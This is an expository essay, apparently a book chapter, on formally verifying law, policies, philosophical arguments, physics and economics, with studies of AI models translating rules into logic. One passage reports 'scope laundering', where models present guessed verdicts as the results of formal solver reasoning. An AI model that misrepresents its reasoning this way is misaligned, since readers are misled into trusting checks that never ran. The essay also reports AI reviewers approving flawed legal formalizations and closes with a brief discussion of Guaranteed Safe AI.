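Kallel and El Louadi suggest labelling formal results by how much scrutiny they have had. At the first level, only a kernel has checked the proof. At the second, its authors have also separated the statements so that others can examine them. At the third, a named expert has examined the statement, and at the fourth, somebody has also argued in print that it matches the informal question. Kallel and El Louadi put the August release at the second level. The Riemann Hypothesis proof would rank higher, because experts had vetted its formal statement.

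## Evidence from law: statutes and policies turned into logic

Law is a good test of whether formal checking can extend beyond mathematics. Lawyers already work from written rules, though they argue about what the rules mean, and people can lose money or citizenship when someone misapplies them. Researchers have translated statutes into logic by hand since at least the 1980s. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how well AI systems can do it.

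### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student in a research group at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. She took two months and had no help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes the project. The translation covers about 50 of the Act's 73 pages and has roughly 500 rules, written for the logic programming language Prolog. It leaves out most of the material on amendments to other laws, criminal offences and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion.

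The Act's first rule, on citizenship by birth, comes out roughly like this. A person X is a British citizen if:

- X was born in the United Kingdom;
- the birth was on or after the day the Act took effect; and
- at the time of the birth, X's mother or father was a British citizen or had settled in the country.

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it prompts the user for Peter's date and place of birth, who his father is and whether his father was a citizen. The user can ask why a question matters, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply.

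The Act also leaves phrases such as "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. The team left these as conditions for a person to judge, so an answer might read "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They treated official discretion similarly. The Secretary of State may extend one twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the program has an ordinary rule and a second rule that applies only if the Secretary of State has extended the limit. The program can work out what follows from that decision, but it can't determine whether the Secretary of State should make it.

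This works well for the Nationality Act because the vague phrases appear only at the lowest level of detail. Most questions about citizenship depend on dates, places and parents. The team chose the Act partly because it was controversial, and also because it was fairly self-contained and case law had not yet complicated it. They tested the program on only a limited number of people, real and imaginary, and said they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general.

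They also encountered the grounding regress in practice. They wrote that people can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, so they have to formalize a statute by trial and error. For example, they had already written rules about whether one person is another's parent when they reached Section 47, under which a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Since the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, parenthood now depended on the date, and they had to revise every rule that referred to parenthood.

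### Rules with exceptions

Statutes often give a general rule and list its exceptions somewhere else. The Nationality Act program assumes that an exception doesn't apply unless the program can derive that it does. This use of the closed world assumption nearly always gave the right result but failed for abandoned babies.

Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose nobody knows who the parents are. A program that uses the closed world assumption throughout would reason as follows:

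1. It looks for a parent who qualifies and finds none.
2. It concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It takes this as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship.

That is the opposite of what Parliament intended, because the program treats a failure to show that a parent qualifies as proof that neither parent does. The team's solution was to draw that conclusion only when the user has identified both parents and neither qualifies.

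Working through the case also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later found the parents and neither had qualified, the reason for treating the child as a citizen would disappear, but the Act made no provision for this. Officials who had helped draft the Act saw the program in January 1984 and said that such a tool could help people write rules as well as apply them.

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, lets a programmer write a base rule and attach exceptions to it. Each piece of code sits next to the legal text it comes from, so a lawyer can compare the two. People have used Catala on French tax and benefit rules. Suppose a town pays 200 a month to residents on low incomes, but 100 if they are students and 300 if they are over 70. An ordinary program would give a 72-year-old student whichever amount its programmer tested for first. A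 Catala program stops and reports a conflict, unless someone has specified which exception takes priority. The town council then has to decide which amount applies.

The designers of the language Catala found an error in the official software for French family benefits while formalizing the rules. Catala exposes exceptions that conflict with each other, but it can't detect an exception that everyone forgot to write down.

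### AI systems that translate tax forms

Sadri and the Catala programmers did their translating by hand. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had AI models translate American tax forms and their instructions. Forms have less legal authority than statutes but are much easier to formalize, because officials have already divided the law into numbered cells with an instruction for each. The system works in four steps:

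1. A conventional program extracts every cell from the form.
2. A language model reads the official instructions and writes a function for each cell that the taxpayer has to calculate.
3. The system runs these functions on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every cell.
4. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that cell, and the system tests everything again.

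The team then froze the program and tested it on returns that accountants had written independently. The program has more than 10,000 lines of Lean and covers 26 forms with 1,847 cells. Some results depend on a chain of 30 calculations.

The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns on which every cell was right.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fills in the return itself | 38.0 | 40.0 | not reported |
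| The same, with web search | 66.0 | 64.0 | not reported |
| Model writes a program once | 95.0 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Model debugs the whole program | 100.0 | 95.0 | 37.5 |
| Model repairs the program cell by cell | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |

Han and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 66 and 100 per cent. Most of that gain came from having GPT-6 write a program, since its first program already scored 95. Ordinary debugging also reached 100. It worked better than cell-by-cell repair for Claude Opus 5.5, but much worse for GPT-5.5. The scores also aren't quite comparable. The paper describes 51 test returns, but the 2025 percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs. The 2024 percentages do fit 51 returns, and GPT-6's first program got all of them right.

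Although the program is in Lean, most of this checking was testing, not proof. The test returns exercised about 73 per cent of the program's branches, so a perfect score leaves more than a quarter untested. The team also sampled 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's program and had an AI agent try to prove each one equivalent to a reference version. The agent succeeded for 43 and found inputs on which the two versions gave different results for the other seven. Claude's version was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference was wrong and gave widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

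In that last case, formal comparison added to testing by finding a mistake in the standard everyone was measuring against. But the prover could only show that the two versions differed, so somebody had to read the instructions to find out which was right.

### Translating a rule twice

Most legal rules have no reference translation into logic to compare with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) look for evidence that a translation is faithful without one. A language model translates a rule into a formula. A separate call to the model, given only the formula, describes it in English. A third call, given only that description, translates it back into logic. An SMT solver, a kind of automatic prover, then either proves the two formulas equivalent or finds a case in which they differ.

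If the formulas differ, one of the three steps went wrong, but the first formula may still be wrong even if they agree. Suppose the town owes the benefit to any resident who has lived there for six months and earns under 1,000.

1. The first translation leaves out the six months.
2. The English description of that formula correctly says that any resident earning under 1,000 is owed the benefit.
3. The second translation correctly expresses this description.
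4. The solver proves that the two formulas are equivalent.

The mistake survived because it was made in the first step and every later step was carried out correctly. Two analysts who translate a rule separately both read the original. In the round trip, only the first translation is made from the original, so the later steps can't recover a condition that the first translator dropped. The round trip is probably better at detecting confusing formulas than clear but wrong ones.

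The team tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Both models had to use a vocabulary the researchers had prepared for each code. When the formulas disagreed, a model identified the failed step and the system repaired it, up to three times.

| Code and model | Agreed at first (%) | Agreed after repair (%) |
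|---|---|---|
| Transportation, Claude | 44.7 | 85.3 |
| Transportation, GPT | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed the error to the first step, mainly because it was instructed to examine that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses for GPT, agreement rose to 90.7 per cent for transportation and 94.7 per cent for wildlife.

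Repairing formulas until they agree might make them agree without making them faithful to the original rule, much as models learn to satisfy a grader. A separate check in the study can help test this. A small language model compared the original rule with the English description and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across both models and both codes, the team's counts add up to 258 of 453 translations agreeing before repair and 378 afterwards. The small model flagged 15.1 per cent of the agreeing translations both before and after repair. So repair doesn't seem to have made agreement a worse sign of a faithful translation, although the small model is unreliable on legal language.

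Agreement was also some evidence that a formula was faithful to its rule. The small model was 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to flag a rule that failed the round trip as one that passed. One of the researchers then read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a detail wrong. None was badly wrong. The sample is too small to establish how much more likely a passing formula is to be faithful, but it suggests that most failures are false alarms.

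For some rules, every repair method failed. Several of these rules needed a concept that the prepared vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, exceptions whose meaning was reversed when they were translated back from English, or numerical limits that depended on something else. Amrollahi and colleagues also formalized each rule on its own, so the experiment didn't test the difficulty Section 47 caused in the Nationality Act, where one provision changes the meaning of many others.

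### What contracts leave unstated

A formula that faithfully translates a legal text may still support fewer conclusions than a lawyer would draw from that text. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the clause entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

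In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose except those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The clause doesn't guarantee that, so the strict answer is "neutral", though most people would accept the claim.

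The examples came from an existing dataset whose labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation. When the researchers relabelled them by the strict standard, 89 changed to "neutral" and only 18 changed from "neutral" to another label. The paper's totals for the examples range from 400 to 610. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. So even people trying to apply the strict standard often can't tell whether an inference needs an extra assumption.

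Five models then did the task in several ways: answering directly, translating the text into logic and reasoning over the formulas themselves, and translating it and using a solver to get the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the strict labels.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
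| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

When the models answered directly, their most common mistake was to call a neutral claim entailed. Claude did this on 20.3 per cent of all examples. When they reasoned over formulas, all five models did better than the solver. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models adding assumptions that aren't in the text, whereas the solver returned "neutral" when a link was missing.

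That explanation is incomplete. The labels were strict, so an unsupported assumption should usually have lowered a model's score. The solver also received faulty translations. After three attempts at correction, 28.7 per cent of Llama's solver programs and 23.6 per cent of DeepSeek's were still unusable, and the researchers appear to have counted these as errors. A model can sometimes get the right answer without following its own faulty formula.

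Either way, the model's answer doesn't come from the formula. The researchers call this scope laundering: a model presents a verdict as the result of formal reasoning, but running the solver on the same formulas gives "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 per cent when unusable programs are excluded. A reader who sees formulas followed by a conclusion may therefore think a solver has checked the inference, when the model has only guessed the solver's result.

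A solver's verdict of "neutral" isn't necessarily better legal advice. Lawyers rely on background assumptions all the time and would be of little use to clients if they didn't. The researchers suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. That seems a much better use of a solver than replacing the lawyer.

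### Legal mistakes that AI reviewers missed

Translations of law into logic can also contain wrong assumptions. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in translations of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One AI agent wrote a realistic scenario, a formal rule and a list of facts. Four others scored the scenario, syntax, logic and law, and the first agent revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100. From 400 samples that passed, six human annotators chose 120 that seemed especially clear and divided them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed their decisions.

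Article 20 lets people ask a company for their data in a form they can take elsewhere. In one case, a subscriber to a fitness app wants to move to a competitor, but the company offers her only screenshots or PDF summaries. Under the formal rule, she has the right if she has requested her own personal data, the company processes it automatically, and the processing rests on a contract or her consent, with an exception for harm to other people's rights. The rule correctly omits the company's refusal, which has no bearing on whether she has the right.

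A formal rule can be logically valid and run without errors but still get the law wrong because its concepts are poorly chosen. One such rule treated a workplace health programme as a single activity, although the law requires a separate justification for each organization and purpose. In one case, an employer hires an outside health provider to examine its machine operators, and the provider may lawfully process their medical data. The employer's personnel department then asks for details such as anxiety scores and medication. The rule extended the provider's exception to the employer, so it wrongly classified the transfer as lawful.

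In another case, an online pharmacy's customer left the box for marketing emails unticked. The AI agent listed as facts that the emails were necessary for the pharmacy's legitimate interests and that the customer's rights didn't outweigh those interests. A court would have to decide both points, but the agent assumed the answers before any logical deduction began, and the AI reviewers accepted this.

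Nguyen and colleagues conclude that automatic formalization works best when a legal norm has explicit conditions that trigger it. It works badly for absolute rights, narrow exceptions, duties that people breach by failing to act, and duties that depend on the level of risk. AI reviewers had approved all the bad cases, so their review is no substitute for a lawyer's. But the annotators picked the clearest samples, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes occur.

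### Checking answers against policies

Companies can also check a chatbot's answers against their own rules using Automated Reasoning checks, a service sold by Amazon. A language model translates a policy document, such as one on parental leave, into formal rules that the customer can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into the same formal terms. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something unstated.

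Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reports a narrower measure, soundness above 99 per cent, which means that the system very rarely approves an invalid answer. The system can translate an answer into logic several times and compare the translations, which makes mistakes less likely but leaves more answers unconfirmed. A customer therefore also needs to know how many correct answers the system approves. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker approves 120 of those and 2 of the 200 incorrect ones. It wrongly approves only 1 per cent of the incorrect answers but fails to confirm 680 correct ones.

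*VeriCoT*, a 2025 paper by Feng, Weir and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, presents a method that checks each step of a model's written reasoning as well as the final answer. In the paper's example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies in 2023 for a benefit that a document grants to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.

1. The model states when Charlie was born and where he lives. VeriCoT finds this in the question and accepts it as a premise.
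2. The model says he is at most 18. This doesn't follow yet, so VeriCoT adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
3. The model says that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. This follows from the document's rule about children under 21.
4. The model concludes that Charlie qualifies, which follows from the earlier steps.

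A solver checks that each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. If a step doesn't, VeriCoT reports that it contradicts them, lacks support or can't be translated into logic. The paper contains a small mistake of the kind this check should catch. It says that if the model had claimed Charlie was at most 15, the claim would contradict the premise about age. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with being at most 15, so the solver should report a lack of support instead.

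The team tested the method on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Subject | Reasoning that passed (%) | Correct answers among those (%) | Correct answers overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

In tax law, VeriCoT could confirm fewer than one answer in six, although four in five were correct. The share that passed rose to about 25 per cent when the model revised its reasoning in response to the objections. The most common problem was a step without adequate support. The reasoning may have been poor, or the model may have left out something a human reader would take for granted.

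Outside the puzzles, answers that passed were only modestly more likely to be correct, and 13 per cent of the tax answers that passed were still wrong. Passing means that the formal conclusion follows from premises that a language model found or supplied. A second model judged 83.9 per cent of the common-sense premises in tax law acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the premises or the translations into logic are right. The method is still useful because it lists the premises, so someone who knows tax law can find a dubious one without reconstructing the whole argument.

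### Has the boundary moved?

Calculations formalize best. A good model can now turn the official instructions for tax forms into a long, nearly correct program. Eligibility rules that depend on recorded facts also formalize well, including those for citizenship by birth and the right to move one's data. Deadlines are mostly arithmetic, but someone has to decide when the period begins. Nobody knows exactly when an abandoned baby was born, so "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" uses the date of discovery and describes it as an approximation.

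Like "good character", "reasonable" and "good faith" can be conditions in a program, but someone still has to decide whether they apply, as Hart would have expected. Legislators can remove some of these decisions, for example by replacing "reasonable notice" with "14 days' notice". Past court rulings can also suggest rules of thumb, though these won't cover every new case.

Translating rules into logic now costs much less where the rules are already explicit. The US Internal Revenue Service spent at least $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its tax filing system, although that covered much more than translating the rules. The need for human judgement has always been an obstacle too. One student translated most of the Nationality Act in a summer, but the phrases she left to human judgement would still need it today.

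A language model can now supply the missing judgement. The 1983 program left open whether Peter was of good character and gave a qualified answer, whereas the agent in the pharmacy case simply recorded that the company's interests prevailed. A model's opinion may be useful, and people can test how often it agrees with judges. But it can be wrong, and a formal proof that uses it as a premise is no more reliable than the opinion. An answer in the old form, "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", at least lets the reader see which part nobody has checked.

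## What a checked argument shows when its premises are in dispute

The conclusion "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character" is useful because an official can investigate his character. In philosophy, science and safety engineering, people may have disputed the condition for decades. A machine can still verify that the conclusion follows from the condition, but the benefit is less obvious.

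The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so a person's doubt about the conclusion shouldn't exceed the sum of their doubts about the premises. Someone who gives each of two premises a probability of 0.95 should give the conclusion at least 0.90. With five premises at 0.9 each, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.5, and with ten it falls to 0, although the conclusion may still be likely for other reasons.

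The limit also means that someone who is 95 per cent sure the conclusion is false must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 95 per cent. They can't accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, so they have to decide which premises they doubt.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles, without evidence about the world. Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that in 1970 he showed the logician Dana Scott some notes on it and asked him to keep them confidential. Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar anyway, and philosophers have discussed it ever since.

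The argument uses modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A statement is necessary in one world if it is true in every world accessible from there, and possible if it is true in at least one of them. The argument's only undefined term is "positive", which applies to properties. Scott's version has five axioms:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
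2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

It also has three definitions. A God-like being has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. The proof then goes as follows:

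1. Every positive property could have an instance. If nothing could have it, it would necessarily imply every property, since there could be no counterexample. It would even imply its own negation, which would then be positive too, and the first axiom forbids that.
2. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. All the being's properties are positive, because if one weren't, its negation would be, and the being would have the negation instead. Positive properties are also positive in every accessible world, so any God-like being there has them as well.
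4. A God-like being has necessary existence, because that is positive. So if a God-like being exists in one world, there is one in every world accessible from it.
5. By step 2, there is a God-like being in some accessible world. If our world is accessible from that one, there is a God-like being in ours too, and by step 4 there must be one.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used proof assistants to verify that Scott's version of Gödel's argument is valid, and announced the result in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013).

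### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's own 1970 manuscript is not so sound. It defines an essence without requiring the thing to have the property. In 2013 the automatic prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's premises, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016) describe in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*. In simplified form, it runs like this:

1. Nothing can differ from itself. The property of differing from itself therefore implies every property, since there could be no counterexample. Under the 1970 definition, it is an essence of everything, including Ana.
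2. For Ana to have necessary existence, something would have to have each of her essences, so something would have to differ from itself. The same goes for everything else, so nothing can have necessary existence.
3. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing can have, and it too implies every property, including differing from itself. Since necessary existence is positive, differing from itself must be positive as well.
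4. But differing from itself also implies its own negation, which would then be positive too. Gödel's axioms rule this out.

Anything follows from contradictory premises, so Gödel's manuscript supports God's existence no better than God's nonexistence. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say nobody had noticed the inconsistency since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. One commentator, Robert Adams, saw that a property nothing can have would count as an essence and that this had undesirable consequences, but he didn't point out the contradiction. Leo-II's derivation was hard to read, and the two researchers needed a long time to understand it.

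Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction. Gödel's earlier notes also contain it, so he may have left it out by mistake in 1970. On a mailing list in 2022, Timothy Chow called the problem a "minor, fixable bug", to which Benzmueller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported it before Leo-II. Both points seem fair, since the repair takes one clause, but experts had discussed the argument for forty years without clearly stating what was wrong.

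### Why every truth becomes necessary

Scott's premises imply that whatever is true could not have been otherwise, which many people find unacceptable. Suppose Ana earns 900. A God-like being then has the property of being such that Ana earns 900, an odd property that the logic allows. By step 3 of the proof, being God-like necessarily implies every property that a God-like being has, so Ana earns 900 in every accessible world that contains a God-like being. By the argument's conclusion, every accessible world contains one. Ana therefore earns 900 in all of them, and could not have earned anything else.

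The same reasoning works for any truth, so whatever is true is necessarily true. Philosophers call this modal collapse. According to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out in 1987, long before anyone used a computer to study the argument. The axioms imply that everything is determined, and perhaps that nobody has free will, according to a footnote in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017).

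Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, shows that one cannot avoid modal collapse by dropping a premise and still keep the proof of God's existence, because the collapse needs no premise that the proof doesn't already use. With help from the AI model Claude, he translated the whole study into Lean, which can list the postulates that each proof uses. The proof that a God-like being necessarily exists and the proof of modal collapse use exactly the same postulates: all five axioms and the assumption that accessibility is symmetric (if one world is accessible from another, the reverse also holds).

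The philosophers C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and provers have confirmed that both versions are valid, as Benzmüller (2022) reports in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*. Srećko Kovač has argued that Gödel may have intended the collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that he welcomed it. A person who is confident that Ana could have earned more can instead treat the proof as a reason to reject one of the axioms. The proof doesn't establish which response is right, but it rules out accepting the axioms while denying the collapse.

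### What the machine settled about God

The computer work settled several questions about the logic. Philosophers had disputed whether the argument needs S5, a strong modal logic, but it needs only the symmetry assumption. Without symmetry, Scott's argument fails, and a program found small counterexamples. Scott's axioms are also consistent. The program showed this by finding a situation in which they all hold, though that situation is unlike ours because it consists of one world containing one being, which is God-like.

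Benzmüller and Scott acknowledge that the truth of the axioms is still controversial. Part of the difficulty is that the proof doesn't depend on what "positive" means. When they restated the assumptions for negative properties, the same reasoning proved that there must be an evil being with every negative property. Under the original axioms, they could prove that no such being exists. "Positive" is therefore like "Resident" in Ana's claim, a symbol that could stand for almost anything. Anyone who wants to persuade others with the proof has to explain "positive" in a way that makes all five axioms plausible together, and the kernel can't check whether an explanation does that.

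Experiments with provers also led to a much shorter argument, which avoids the collapse. Its three axioms are that being different from itself is not a positive property, that any property implied by a positive property is positive, and that being God-like is positive. Here one property implies another if everything that has the first also has the second. If nothing were God-like, being God-like would imply every property, including being different from itself. Being different from itself would then be positive, which contradicts the first axiom, so something is God-like.

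An atheist believes that nothing has the property of being God-like, and the first two axioms imply that a property nothing has is not positive. An atheist who accepts those axioms therefore has an immediate reason to reject the third. The longer argument has the same difficulty, but its use of essences and accessible worlds makes the difficulty harder to see.

A formal proof can also reveal that a premise covers more than its author probably meant. Gödel derived the claim that being God-like is positive from the principle that a combination of positive properties is positive, which a footnote extends to "any number of summands". That includes zero, and a combination of no properties is a property that everything has, so the footnote makes that property positive. Benzmüller found that the possible existence of a God-like being follows from this principle and the axiom that a property and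 its negation are never both positive. He thinks this is arguably more than Gödel intended in the footnote. The derivation fails if the principle covers only collections with at least one property. Someone reading the footnote would be unlikely to think of the case of zero.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) thought reason alone could establish a principle of morality. His principle of generic consistency, a relative of the golden rule, tells people to respect the basic rights of those their actions affect as well as their own. Gewirth claimed that anyone who acts at all must accept it or contradict themselves. In outline, each agent should reason as follows:

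1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every such agent has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle. They needed an unusual logic, which *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes as combining a logic of conditional obligations with a treatment of validity that depends on context, such as who is speaking. The speaker matters because Gewirth's argument is about what each agent must say about themselves. The automatic provers helped to reveal and fix some "(minor) issues" in the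 argument.

The most disputed step is from the second line to the third. A proof checker won't derive "others ought not to take my freedom" from "my freedom is a necessary good for me" unless someone adds a premise connecting them, because the two statements use different concepts. Critics have long objected that a thoroughly selfish person could value their freedom and fight anyone who threatened it without thinking the attacker was doing anything wrong.

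Most arguments can survive an extra premise, since their proponents can try to defend it. An extra premise is a more serious problem for Gewirth because he claims that denying his principle is self-contradictory, which requires that no agent can consistently deny any premise in the proof. If an agent could consistently deny even one, the proof would show only that people who already accept certain ideas about rights should apply them to everyone. Each premise in the formal version is therefore a place to test his claim.

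The move from "I" to "every agent" is safer. If a proof uses nothing about me except that I am an agent, it works for every other agent too. But someone could claim a right on different grounds, such as being exceptionally intelligent, and the reasoning would then extend that right only to other exceptionally intelligent agents. A checker can verify that Gewirth's proof doesn't use such a premise, but this doesn't oblige anyone to base their claim on agency.

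The choice of logic is also open to dispute. Before starting on Gewirth's argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested whether the axioms of their logic were consistent. According to their source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, a program called Nunchaku found no situation in which all the axioms held, but another program, Nitpick, found one. The axioms are therefore consistent, though Nunchaku's result alone might have suggested otherwise. Even a consistent logic of obligation may misrepresent how obligations work, and philosophers don't agree on a standard one.

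### Theorems about physical models

Scientists can often test their premises, which puts them in a better position than Gödel or Gewirth. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) uses a small example in Lean to show what a proof adds. It defines a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. It then defines the particle's kinetic energy as half the mass times the velocity squared, and proves that this energy is never negative. Lean verifies the proof, but not whether the definitions express the intended physics or whether the model suits the system being studied.

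The difference matters when someone uses the model outside its range. In the same model, one can prove that doubling a particle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. This is accurate for a car, but when an electron accelerates from 40 to 80 per cent of the speed of light, its kinetic energy rises more than sevenfold, because the simple formula holds only at much lower speeds. Lean would still accept the proof without a warning, because the theorem validly follows from the model's premises.

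Physicists nevertheless have good reasons to check their derivations. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a model with two Higgs fields instead of the usual one. When Tooby-Smith formalized it twenty years later, he found that the condition missed some edge cases. In quantum information theory, researchers found a gap in the original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. A later project formalized a corrected proof and found further small imprecisions. Such errors matter even if nobody knows whether the model describes nature, because an experiment can test a theory only if physicists have correctly worked out what the theory predicts.

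A proof can also cover cases that nobody has examined. If physicists study a thousand candidate theories and find the same new particle in each, the next theory might still lack it. Suppose they instead prove that every theory meeting certain assumptions has the particle. If careful experiments then rule the particle out, they can reject all of those theories at once. The proof is useful even when its premises are disputed, because physicists use it to find out which premises to give up.

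Krippendorf and colleagues suggest that physicists can test a definition much as programmers test software, by proving that it has the expected symmetries and gives the right answers in known special cases. This is useful evidence, but the paper warns about theorems whose names sound like physical laws but whose proofs only unpack a definition. For example, someone could define force as mass times acceleration and then "prove" Newton's second law. Lean would accept the proof, but it would provide no evidence about how objects move.

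A physicist using Lean can include an assumption in a theorem's statement, so that the theorem begins with "if", or declare it as an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof in everything that follows. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage declaring axioms because incompatible ones can undermine all later results. Stating the assumptions in each theorem also lets physicists with different assumptions share a library.

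### Two proofs about a minimum wage

Economists have also begun to formalize their work, for example in EconCSLib, a Lean library that Krippendorf and colleagues mention. Two checked theorems in economics can seem to support opposite advice. Suppose the first worker hired in a town adds 39 an hour to output, the second adds 38, and the nth adds 40 − n. To attract n workers, employers must pay at least 10 + n an hour.

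| | Many competing employers | A single employer |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 15 jobs at 25 an hour | 10 jobs at 20 an hour |
| Minimum wage of 28 | 12 jobs | 12 jobs |

Competing employers hire until another worker would add less than the going wage. A single employer stops earlier, because attracting one more worker means raising everyone's pay. Under a minimum wage of 28, an extra worker costs the single employer 28 and leaves the others' pay unchanged, so it hires more people than before. The minimum wage therefore creates two jobs in the single-employer model, while it eliminates three in the model with competing employers.

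A proof assistant could verify both results. They don't contradict each other, because they assume different numbers of employers. If a politician called either result "mathematically proven", that would be true of the model but not necessarily of the actual economy.

The pair of proofs is still useful to people who disagree about the policy. If they accept the rest of the model, they can stop arguing about minimum wages in general and find out how much local employers compete for workers, a narrower question that data might answer.

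### Guarantees about AI systems

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a proposal to use Gewirth's theory to limit the impact of artificial general intelligence. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme from 2024, has a more general plan with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

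Imagine an AI system that controls the gates of a reservoir. The water is 8 metres deep, and the specification requires that it never exceed 10. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 0.5 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 0.6. The system checks the level every hour and keeps the gates fully open whenever the water is at 9 metres or more. A verifier could easily prove that this is safe, because the water can't reach 9.5 metres before the gates open, and from then on it falls.

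If a storm raises the level by 0.8 metres an hour, or a tree blocks a gate, the reservoir may overflow even though the proof is correct. This is the gap between models and the world that Smith and Fetzer described, but it is more worrying when a powerful AI system is looking for ways to achieve its aims. Hydrologists can at least base their models on records of past storms. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice, and "harm" is much harder to specify than a depth of 10 metres.

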